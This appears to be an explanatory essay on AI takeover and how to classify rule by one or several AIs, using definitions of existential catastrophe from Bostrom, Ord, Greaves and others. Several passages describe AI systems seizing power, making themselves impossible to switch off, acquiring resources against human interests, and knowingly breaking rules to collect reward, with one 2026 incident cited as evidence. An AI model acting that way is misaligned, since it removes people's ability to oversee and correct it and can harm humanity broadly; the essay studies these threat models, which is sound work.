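# Whether Rule by One AI or by Many After an AI Takeover Counts as Existential Catastrophe

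## The three outcomes, and where AI rule falls among them

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but many researchers think it could arrive within a few decades or much sooner, and forecasters have begun to ask what world order would follow. They often describe three possible outcomes. In a unipolar outcome, one power controls the future. In a multipolar outcome, several powers share control and none can subdue the rest. The third outcome is existential catastrophe, roughly the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential.

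These answers overlap. If AI systems destroyed or disempowered humanity, they would then hold power themselves, either as one ruler or as several. A world ruled by a single AI is unipolar, because one power controls it, and it may also be a catastrophe. How to classify such a world depends on what counts as disempowering humanity and on how valuable a future run by AI would be. The classification also changes the probabilities that forecasters give.

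### A forecast and its footnote

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned with AI risk publish much of their informal writing, gives the clearest version of the three-way list. The post predicts that advanced AI will shift military power between nations so fast that the present balance cannot last. During this unstable period, a nation might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all rivals at once. According to the post, it is implausible that several groups would hold such a lead at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. The unstable period must therefore end, and there are three stable outcomes it can lead to.

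In the unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of the future. In the multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage through at least the end of the 21st century. The third outcome is existential catastrophe, which the post describes as humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The author considers a world that never builds superintelligence very unlikely and sets it aside. The author also leaves out global nuclear war, having agreed with a commenter that it is not an existential catastrophe, and now treats it as a delay of decades or centuries, after which civilisation would probably face a similar set of possible outcomes.

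In a footnote to the third outcome, the author grants that superintelligent AI can produce a unipolar or multipolar order after humanity's destruction or disempowerment, but writes, "I count these outcomes under 'existential catastrophe'". The author adds that "basically every story in an attempted unipolar or multipolar outcome" can turn into a catastrophe story.

The footnote contains two claims. The first is a rule for counting, which can be more or less useful but not true or false. It is useful here because the author gives each of the three outcomes a probability, and these can add up to one only if no world counts as more than one outcome. The second claim is that a nation's bid for supremacy, or a group of nations' attempt to share power, can end in catastrophe from almost any starting point. Evidence about arms races and AI safety is relevant to the second claim but not to the rule.

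A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control could adopt the rule but doubt that many attempts go wrong. Someone else could agree that nearly every attempt risks handing the world to AI systems, but deny that AI rule must be a catastrophe. The second claim is also weaker than it may look, because "can" doesn't specify how often. The author estimates that separately.

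### How an AI could come to hold power

The post's main text describes a nation able to disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. The footnote assumes that an AI system could end up in the same position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a military advantage sufficient to effectively take over the world, and rejects pursuing it as a strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write of a "strategic monopoly" on power and compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether propaganda and superhuman persuasion, rather than force, could achieve such a takeover.

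Not everyone believes such a lead is attainable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. The paper also cites analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If these sceptics are right, a nation would find it much harder to reach the unipolar outcome by force. It is less clear that the same obstacles would stop an AI, since a nuclear deterrent works by threatening things a government wants to keep.

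The holder of a decisive strategic advantage need not be human. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that advanced AI will probably have its own goals, so a state that relies on it to win supremacy may be relying on a system that does not serve the state.

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or humanity would endorse. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, but the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Developers can also see what a system does in training but not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour once the system is deployed. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents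 hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

An AI with odd goals could make a bid for power because, whatever it is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more resources, and it will do worse if someone switches it off. It could do this without malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but bears the ants no ill will.

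From here on, an AI takeover means that AI systems seize power in a way that leaves humanity destroyed or disempowered. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), uses the word more broadly, for the point at which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. This can happen peacefully, if people hand decisions over to cut costs or keep up with competitors. In the paper's decision tree, what follows takeover depends on whether the AI's goals fit long-run human flourishing. If they do, and the AI can keep correcting them as circumstances change, the outcome is "cornucopia", the best the paper considers. So takeover in this broad sense is not catastrophic by definition. Where cornucopia would fall under the forum post's rule depends on whether flourishing people who cannot interfere with their ruler count as disempowered.

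One commenter objected that the forum post seemed to assume AI would give some nation a decisive advantage before AI itself became the main danger. The author replied that this was not the claim, and that the most likely course is an AI takeover while governments are still occupied with their rivalry or with failed attempts at cooperation. A human faction could take control first if it had a large secret lead and had also solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, but the author calls that combination unlikely.

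### Two different questions

A unipolar outcome has one pole and a multipolar outcome has two or more, where a pole is an actor, or a bloc acting as one, that no other actor can overrule. These terms describe how many hold power, while "existential catastrophe" describes what became of humanity. A list that treats all three as alternatives therefore mixes two classifications, since a unipolar or multipolar outcome can also be an existential catastrophe.

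International relations scholars call the present system anarchy because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". The structure of power would be the same whether a state or an AI ruled.

The table below sorts the outcomes by the number of poles and their kind. Each cell ends with the label implied by the definitions and footnote in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*.

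| | Humans are the poles | AI systems are the poles |
|---|---|---|
| **One pole** | One nation can overpower all others and sets the course of the future. *Unipolar outcome.* | One AI system can overpower every state and every other AI. *Existential catastrophe, if humanity ends up destroyed or disempowered.* |
| **Many poles** | Several nations share control and none can subdue the rest. *Multipolar outcome.* | Several AI systems share control and none can subdue the rest. *Existential catastrophe, on the same condition.* |

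The confusion comes partly from the post using the same terms in two senses. Its main text defines unipolar and multipolar orders by what nations hold, which confines them to the left-hand column. Its footnote then refers to superintelligence achieving "unipolar or multipolar outcomes", which extends the terms to the right-hand column. Under the rule, the terms keep their narrower sense in the list.

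The condition in the right-hand column also matters, because the footnote does not cover a world in which AI systems hold power but humanity is neither destroyed nor disempowered. The unipolar definition does not fit that world, because no nation is in charge. The multipolar definition does fit, though surely not as the author intended, because it requires only that no nation have a decisive advantage, which is true of any world that an AI rules. The author may think that AI poles and a disempowered humanity always go together, but that is a substantive view and needs an argument.

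The author warns that a unipolar outcome could turn into a stable, dystopian authoritarianism, but the definitions leave unclear whether such a world would still count as a unipolar outcome or as a catastrophe under human rulers.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) gives a different set of three outcomes for a race between superpowers: a winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a loss of control leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, or states that are falling behind start a major war. It has no multipolar outcome because it models a world without international coordination on dangerous AI. Like the forum post, it distinguishes a state's victory from an AI's.

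*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026), a short workshop paper, borrows Aristotle's way of sorting regimes by how many rule and for whose benefit. A lone superintelligence with well-aligned goals corresponds to a philosopher-king, and a misaligned one to a tyrant. Several competing holders of superintelligence correspond to an oligarchy, or to an aristocracy if they cooperate for the common good, which Inoue thinks highly improbable. The scheme keeps the number of rulers separate from the fate of the ruled, as a clear classification should. But Inoue's lone ruler may be either an AI system or the organisation that controls it, so the scheme does not distinguish between the table's two columns.

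### Who the poles are

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only the outcomes in the right-hand column. They expect that superintelligent systems, acting on their own to gain and keep power, will shape the future more or less exclusively. They call the outcome unipolar if there is one such system and multipolar if there are several. The polarity problem is their name for the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is, given at least one strategic, power-seeking AI of general ability. Their answer depends on whether a second system can prepare its defences before the first attacks. They allow that people might keep some influence in a world of several superintelligences as members of a coalition, much as small states do now.

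This makes it easy to confuse claims from the two literatures. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar outcomes safer than unipolar ones, by which they mean rule by several AIs rather than one. The forum post also gives attempts at a multipolar outcome better odds of avoiding catastrophe, but it compares an arrangement among nations with one nation's bid for supremacy. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other.

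The older term "singleton" covers both columns. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code, if the code spread everywhere, enforced itself and coordinated behaviour across the world. It can contain a great many independent agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

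Bostrom adds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so the term does not imply that humanity fared well or badly. LessWrong's reference entry *Singleton* goes further, stating that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and may obliterate it on coming to power. Under this usage, a world can be both a singleton and an existential catastrophe.

David Matolcsi takes a similar approach in *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 post. He expects the world to reach a stable military unipolarity, something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, probably within our lifetimes. The holder could be a misaligned AI, a country that has won a war, or a coalition formed by treaty. Under the forum post's three outcomes, the AI would count as catastrophe, the victorious country as unipolar, and the coalition as multipolar. Matolcsi can therefore call unipolarity likely without contradicting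 a forecaster who gives the unipolar outcome a low probability.

The treaty case raises the question of when several actors count as one. Any large actor can also be described as many smaller ones. Most discussions of world politics treat the United States as a single power, though it consists of some 330 million people with different values. Similarly, a large population of slightly different AI systems could agree on a common government and act through it. One suggestion from forum discussion starts from why people care about the number of poles, which is mostly that separate powers might fight or fail to cooperate. On that view, actors are separate poles only if conflict between them is a real possibility. A thousand copies of one AI with the same goals would then be one pole, and so would a coalition whose treaty has removed any real possibility of war among its members. A rival view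 counts agents separately whenever their values differ in more than trivial ways, which would make almost every future multipolar.

The test of real conflict is the more useful of the two, though its answers are a matter of degree and can change over time. Growiec and Prettner doubt that a balance among AI systems would last, because software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, and a slightly more intelligent system would widen its lead by improving itself and taking over more hardware. One system may eventually dominate the rest. If so, the outcome in the lower right cell of the table could turn into the one in the upper right.

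It can be just as hard to decide whether the poles are human. Matolcsi points out that a treaty against building superintelligence is only really stable if the AI systems that police it are too strong for any signatory to fight off. Those systems would then hold the force behind rules that humans wrote. He suggests that the major powers might still be able to dissolve the arrangement by agreement. If they could, humans would be able to overrule the enforcers and would remain the poles. If they couldn't, the treaty would belong in the right-hand column, even if the AI systems followed its terms exactly.

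## What makes an event an existential catastrophe

Whether rule by one AI or by many counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, all of which cover an asteroid impact that sterilises the planet, but only some clearly cover a superintelligence that kills everyone and then builds its own civilisation.

### Bostrom's definition and his four classes

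The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea into use. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used the term for threats that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He distinguished these from horrible but endurable disasters, which humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years.

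The definition that most writers now quote comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), often cited as 2013, the year the journal *Global Policy* printed it. An existential risk threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". An existential catastrophe is the event that such a risk threatens. Extinction must be premature to count, so if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then perishes in the heat death of the universe, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

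Nick Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, which he defines as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
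- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines it this way because the boundaries of a biological species need not match what people have reason to value. If humans evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with people alive today, the change might be very desirable. He adds that permanently ruling out such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

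In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He says that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He distinguishes three kinds: a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

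Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. But in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he says that if humans "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should cover those too.

This is far from everyday usage. If machines killed the last human being, most people would say that humanity was extinct, however intelligent the machines were. Torres (2023), in an essay on the ethics of human extinction, discusses the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who welcomes the replacement of humans by machines but still treats it as extinction. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec hoped to help bring this replacement about. On Torres's reading, he holds that the end of *Homo sapiens* would be a great tragedy if no machine replacements arrived with it, but very good if they did. Usage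 varies somewhat, though. Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction, and takes as the prototype a disappearance that leaves no successors.

In Bostrom's and Ord's sense, then, replacement by AI is not automatically extinction. Suppose a superintelligence kills every human and goes on to develop science and industry far beyond anything humans managed. Three of Bostrom's four classes don't cover this case. It isn't human extinction as he defines it, because an intelligence that originated on Earth survives. It isn't permanent stagnation, because Bostrom notes that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would count as technologically mature. Subsequent ruination requires a civilisation to be mature and have good prospects before things go wrong, so a takeover before maturity doesn't qualify.

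Flawed realization is the only category left, and it covers a world only if that world realizes a small part of the value it could have had. One of Bostrom's examples is a future in which machines replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness, so that arguably nobody is there to enjoy its wealth. On a strict reading of his definition, whether AI killing every human is an existential catastrophe depends on a judgement about the worth of what comes after.

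Bostrom has not always read "Earth-originating intelligent life" so strictly. His 2002 paper uses "bangs" for the sudden extinction of such life, and its examples include a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculating device. That superintelligence would itself be intelligent life from Earth by his later gloss, so he seems to have had the everyday sense in mind. He does something similar in the later paper, where he considers a new intelligent species evolving on Earth after humans have died out. The new species would also fit the gloss, yet he still counts the human extinction as a catastrophe.

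Convergence Analysis avoids this difficulty by speaking of humanity "or its descendants", which excludes an unrelated species. It is less clear whether the phrase excludes a misaligned AI, which descends from people in the sense that they built it. Another of the group's posts, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, counts humanity's replacement as "extinction" unless the replacement is a descendant that "we'd be happy to be replaced by", and few people would be happy to be replaced by an AI that killed them.

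In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of possible definitions, the philosopher Hilary Greaves adds another condition. She thinks humans are special because they are both highly intelligent and highly sentient, so any replacement should be both. She treats Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent, which they are for pandemics or nuclear war. But the differences matter for AI, because a machine might do brilliant science without feeling anything, or without any regard for moral reasons.

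| Sense of "humanity" | What has to survive | If AI kills every human and founds its own civilisation, is humanity extinct? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | *Homo sapiens* | Yes |
| Bostrom | Earth-originating life capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture | No |
| Ord | Humans, or new moral agents that they give rise to | Yes, unless the AI systems respond to moral reasons |
| Greaves | Earth-originating life that is intelligent and sentient | Yes, unless the AI systems are sentient |

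An event with a "no" in the last column may still be a catastrophe of another kind. Ord's examples of dystopia include a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are.

### From extinction to lost value

Greaves considers four ways to define existential catastrophe: by extinction, by the value an event actually destroys, by the expected value it destroys, and by lost potential.

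Her best extinction-based definition of existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She writes "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because people who had settled other planets would survive if the Earth became uninhabitable. Even this definition is a stand-in for the loss of what she wants the long future to contain, large numbers of beings whose lives go well. She therefore allows that a non-sentient AI could take over and wipe out humanity without causing an existential catastrophe, provided it went on to create many such beings.

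Defining existential catastrophe by extinction alone leaves too much out. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes agriculture impossible for decades and everyone dies. Under an extinction definition, the catastrophe occurs at the eruption, but the regime had done most of the damage thousands of years earlier.

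Greaves keeps extinction as the benchmark, counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, which she admits is controversial. It is unclear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views in population ethics, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Some philosophers give such priority to preventing suffering that an empty future seems less terrible to them. Others think humans harm animals so much that early human extinction would be a net gain. Anyone who holds one of these views would need a different benchmark.

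On the simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes the welfare of other creatures whose fate depends on humanity, but not the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet.

Under this definition, nobody can be certain at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. If a group uses AI to seize the whole world, and its rule looks permanent but collapses after a few years, the seizure was never an existential catastrophe. Forecasters can still estimate how likely a takeover is to be one.

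More strangely, trivial acts can qualify. Suppose someone helps a pedestrian across the road, the small delay changes who is born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent tyranny. Helping the pedestrian then counts as an existential catastrophe, because it brought about the loss. Greaves considers requiring the loss to be part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami. But this would exclude the cases the term is meant to cover, because nearly all the loss in an existential catastrophe lies in the long future that follows. She finds it a little strange but not absurd that trivial acts can qualify, and keeps the after-the-fact definition as a reasonable alternative to the one she prefers.

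### The expected-value test

Expected value is an average over possible futures, with each weighted by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and Greaves turned the proposal into an exact test. An event C is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value of humanity's future:

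E − E_C > α × (E − E_X)

Here E is the expected value of how things go, given the evidence before the event. E_C is the expected value if the event happens, and E_X is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value lost if the event happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost if humanity goes extinct. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and she thinks it should be, because the ordinary concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

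Suppose immediate extinction is worth 0 and the future as it now stands is worth 100. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it leaves a future worth less than 50 at α = 50%, or less than 10 at α = 90%. An AI takeover that left a future worth 30 would qualify at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. A takeover that led to endless misery could leave a future with negative value, which is a greater loss than extinction.

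Ord's wording fits the higher threshold better. He leaves the exact cut-off vague, but writes that in any existential catastrophe most of humanity's potential is gone and "very little remains". Convergence Analysis classifies smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", and warns that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

The test measures a drop in expected value, so its result depends on the expected value beforehand. Suppose two forecasters agree that a future under human control would be worth 100 and an AI-run future 10. The first thinks an AI takeover is 10% likely, which gives an expected value of 91. A takeover would lower that by 81, or 89%. The second thinks a takeover is 90% likely and starts from an expected value of 19, which a takeover would lower by 9, or 47%. At α = 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe by the first forecaster's estimates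 but not by the second's, even though they agree on how bad it would be. The gap between the two percentages closes only if the AI-run future is worth no more than extinction, since both forecasters would then lose everything.

Greaves acknowledges that a bad outcome may not count if it is already almost certain, because it is then close to being the status quo. This makes the test awkward to apply to AI takeover, since the more likely someone thinks a takeover is, the weaker their grounds for calling it a catastrophe.

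She discusses a related puzzle about the past. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, then by 2023 the evidence already includes it, so supposing that it happened doesn't make the future look any worse. She suggests asking whether it was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it began. Forecasters could similarly agree on a date from which to measure the loss, though they would still disagree about what the evidence showed on that date.

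### Secret lock-in: news of a catastrophe and the catastrophe itself

"Supposing that the event happens" can mean either conditioning on it or counterfactually imaging on it. When we condition on an event, we treat it as something we have learned, and revise our beliefs about everything it is evidence for, including its hidden causes. For example, if we learn that a barometer's needle has dropped, we should expect a storm. Counterfactual imaging is more like pushing the needle down by hand, which gives us no reason to expect a storm. We hold fixed whatever the event does not cause, and ask what would follow if the event happened.

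Imaging takes the probability of each possible world in which the event does not occur and moves it to the worlds that would have resulted if the event had occurred. Greaves borrows the method from the debate over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory where one choice is strong evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it.

Her case "Secret lock-in" shows why the difference matters, where lock-in means an arrangement of power that has become practically impossible to reverse. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. The people living under it organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. The question is what to say about the day everyone else finds out that the regime is permanent.

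Suppose that before people discover evidence of lock-in, they think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if they overthrow it and 0 if they can't. The expected value is 80. Conditioning on the discovery makes permanence nearly certain, so the expected value falls to about 0 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Imaging leaves the expected value at 80, because finding evidence of lock-in does not cause lock-in. Most of the probability stays on worlds where the regime could still fall and the evidence is misleading. Greaves prefers the imaging result, since the discovery only tells people about a catastrophe that had already happened.

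An existential catastrophe dates from the point at which recovery became impossible, even if nobody noticed. An AI takeover could easily happen this way, with a system making itself impossible to switch off long before anyone tried. Ord likewise dates the catastrophe to the point of no return when he discusses slow disasters such as climate change. Convergence Analysis cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who has described a failure of AI alignment in which there may be no single moment when people generally recognize that things have gone wrong.

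Imaging gives the right date for the catastrophe only if the description of the event includes the lock-in. With the same numbers as before, the expected value before the takeover is 100. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 80, because there is still an 80% chance of removing the dictatorship, and this is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and nobody can ever remove it" lowers it to 0. Likewise, "an AI takes power" and "an AI takes power irreversibly" are different events.

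Greaves also considers using objective chances in place of evidence. These are the chances used in ordinary descriptions of human affairs, rather than those of fundamental physics. An example is President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this approach, a catastrophe occurs between two dates if the chances worsen enough from one to the other. The secret dictatorship then qualifies when lock-in occurs, without any need for imaging, because the chance of recovery drops whether or not anyone knows. The approach also works for catastrophes that everyone has long known about. But chances differ between levels of description, such as biology, psychology and social science, so using them requires choosing which level matters. Greaves leans towards evidence for that reason, but does not claim to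 have settled the question.

### Lost potential and the narrow escape hatch

Most writers on existential risk, including Bostrom and Ord, define catastrophe by lost potential. Greaves tries three readings of the word "potential".

If "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, it might never fall, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity down to the last atom.

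In her more politically realistic case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and advanced technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as before, so potential in this sense has hardly changed, yet almost everything of value has probably been lost. If the future was worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0, the expected value after the takeover is 1, a loss of 99%, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe for either value of α.

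Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar case to argue against the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition. Suppose a regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Refusing to call it an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as a regime with no escape. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent. Defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value avoids this problem. The takeover is then a catastrophe even if people later escape, and the escape is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly raises expected value. If the chance of escape instead disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of the little expected value that remained.

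Permanence therefore comes in degrees, and α sets the degree required. With the numbers above, a takeover is an existential catastrophe at α = 50% if the chance of overthrowing the new ruler is below 50%, and at α = 90% if that chance is below 10%. An AI takeover from which humanity had a 30% chance of recovering would therefore count at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

Another reading defines potential as the expected value of the future, assuming humanity does the best it can. Greaves rejects this because many scenarios worry people precisely when they don't expect humanity to behave well, and assuming the best possible conduct would rule out the danger by definition. She instead identifies potential with expected value itself, and concludes that it is less confusing to speak of expected value directly.

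Her preferred definition still includes the word "permanent". She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all of whom live in constant torture. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but researchers don't worry about dangers of this kind, and requiring permanence excludes them. Keeping the requirement doesn't have to bring back the earlier dilemma. If "permanent" means that expected welfare, judged at the time of the event, is lower across the whole future, the definition covers the regime with the escape hatch while still excluding the sadist case.

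### Definitions with and without a theory of value

The third outcome in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, humanity's destruction or disempowerment, is defined descriptively. An observer needs no theory of what makes a future good to check whether humans survive and can overrule the machines, so a utilitarian and a Catholic looking at the same world could agree on the answer. Greaves's test, by contrast, is evaluative, because applying it requires deciding what an AI-run civilisation is worth compared with the human one it displaced.

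Bostrom points out that two of his four classes, extinction and stagnation, are descriptive, while the other two, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, require a value judgement. He compares existential risk with concepts such as democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some real governments are hard to classify without taking a position on values. Similarly, a lifeless Earth is clearly a case of extinction, but a thriving machine civilisation is a contested case.

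Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, since scientists often avoid openly evaluative terms and people with different values could share the definition. She isn't persuaded, because people would still disagree about values. Under an evaluative definition, they would agree that catastrophes are terrible but argue about which events qualify, while a descriptive one would let them agree on which events qualify but leave them arguing about how bad each one is. She sees no clear advantage in having the disagreement in one place rather than the other.

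For forecasting, the category of humanity's destruction or disempowerment has an advantage over existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense. If two people give it different probabilities, they disagree about what will happen. With Greaves's definition, they may expect exactly the same events and differ only about ethics. A list of outcomes is harder to use if people sort the same worlds differently.

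Under a descriptive definition, an event can count as an existential catastrophe without being bad. Bostrom, whose own classes are descriptive, denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. He counts every premature extinction as one, even though some might be relatively benign on some theories of value. Under the forum post's rule, a machine takeover that disempowered humanity would likewise count as a catastrophe, even if the machines then built a wonderful world. The rule may also miss a terrible world under human rulers, such as the one in "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". Greaves's test applies the same standard to that world as to an equally bad AI regime.

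Greaves describes how writers can turn an evaluative definition into a descriptive one by replacing the value terms with a plain description of the cases they think matter in practice. The result is easier to use and usually narrower, but it depends on the writer's beliefs about facts and values, and readers with other beliefs may find that it covers different cases from the original concept. "Destroyed or disempowered" works well as a substitute for "has lost most of its expected value" if AI rule over a powerless humanity would nearly always be worth little. Someone who doubts that should treat disempowerment and loss of value as separate questions.

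Bostrom argues that people can count a situation as an existential risk if they know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it would in fact be harmless. Someone who is unsure whether an AI civilisation would have any value can therefore call a takeover an existential risk without being sure that it would be an existential catastrophe.

Vague terms also make a descriptive definition unclear. Observers can usually agree on whether people are alive, but "disempowered" is much vaguer. It might describe people who cannot remove an AI government, people who have chosen to hand their decisions to machines, or people who still hold elections that change nothing important.

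## When humanity counts as disempowered

An AI could take control of the world and still leave people alive, fed and housed. Whether they would count as disempowered depends on what kind of power they had lost. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes three forms of disempowerment, and people could suffer one without the others.

### Three forms of disempowerment

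Bales starts from two notions of power. One person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A person has power to do things if they can carry out a wide range of actions. A hermit with good land and tools has a fair amount of power to do things but no power over anyone.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. As an example of legitimate power, Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. AI systems would dominate people if they used their control of the economy and the armed forces to make people work on projects they would otherwise refuse. Some philosophers think having the ability to do this is domination, even if the holder never uses it. By that standard, very capable AI systems in charge of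 crucial military and economic systems would almost certainly dominate humans. Bales focuses on domination that AI systems actually exercise, which is harder to predict.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build good lives for themselves, including their power to get food and shelter, form relationships and find meaning in what they do. If AI systems took most of the world's farmland and energy, people could go hungry even if those systems never gave them orders.

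Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole and comes in degrees. Humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems determine how science, cities and the settlement of space develop. Bales counts human influence of every kind, so humanity is not disenfranchised in his sense if civilisation follows the whims of one human dictator.

The forum post's rule fits best if "disempowered" means disenfranchised. If a single AI controls the course of the future, humans have lost control of it almost by definition, so the claim that rule by one AI disempowers humanity needs no further argument. If "disempowered" means dominated or incapacitated, the claim needs evidence about how the AI would treat people. Rule by several AIs leaves slightly more room for doubt, since humans might keep some influence.

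### The simple argument and its flaw

Many discussions of AI takeover concentrate on showing that AI systems might gain vast power, and say much less about why humans would then lose theirs. Bales reconstructs a simple argument that would fill the gap:

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So if AI systems gain power, others will lose it, and humans will probably be among them.

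He finds that "power" means different things in the first and second premises. The usual argument for the first premise is that resources help with almost any goal, which is a claim about power to do things. But the second premise holds only for illegitimate power over others, where one party can dominate only if another is dominated. It fails for power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while the patients also become able to do more.

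The argument is therefore invalid, though its conclusion may still be true. Anyone defending it has to explain how AI systems' growing abilities would reduce what humans can do or decide.

### How AI power could still cost humans theirs

Competition for resources is the most direct route to human disempowerment. Land and easily reached resources are limited, even though a new mining technique can leave everyone with more metal. An AI that takes enough of them leaves people with less, and it may steal them if theft is easier than production. This can happen whether or not humans are useful or dangerous to the AI, so it remains possible however capable the AI becomes.

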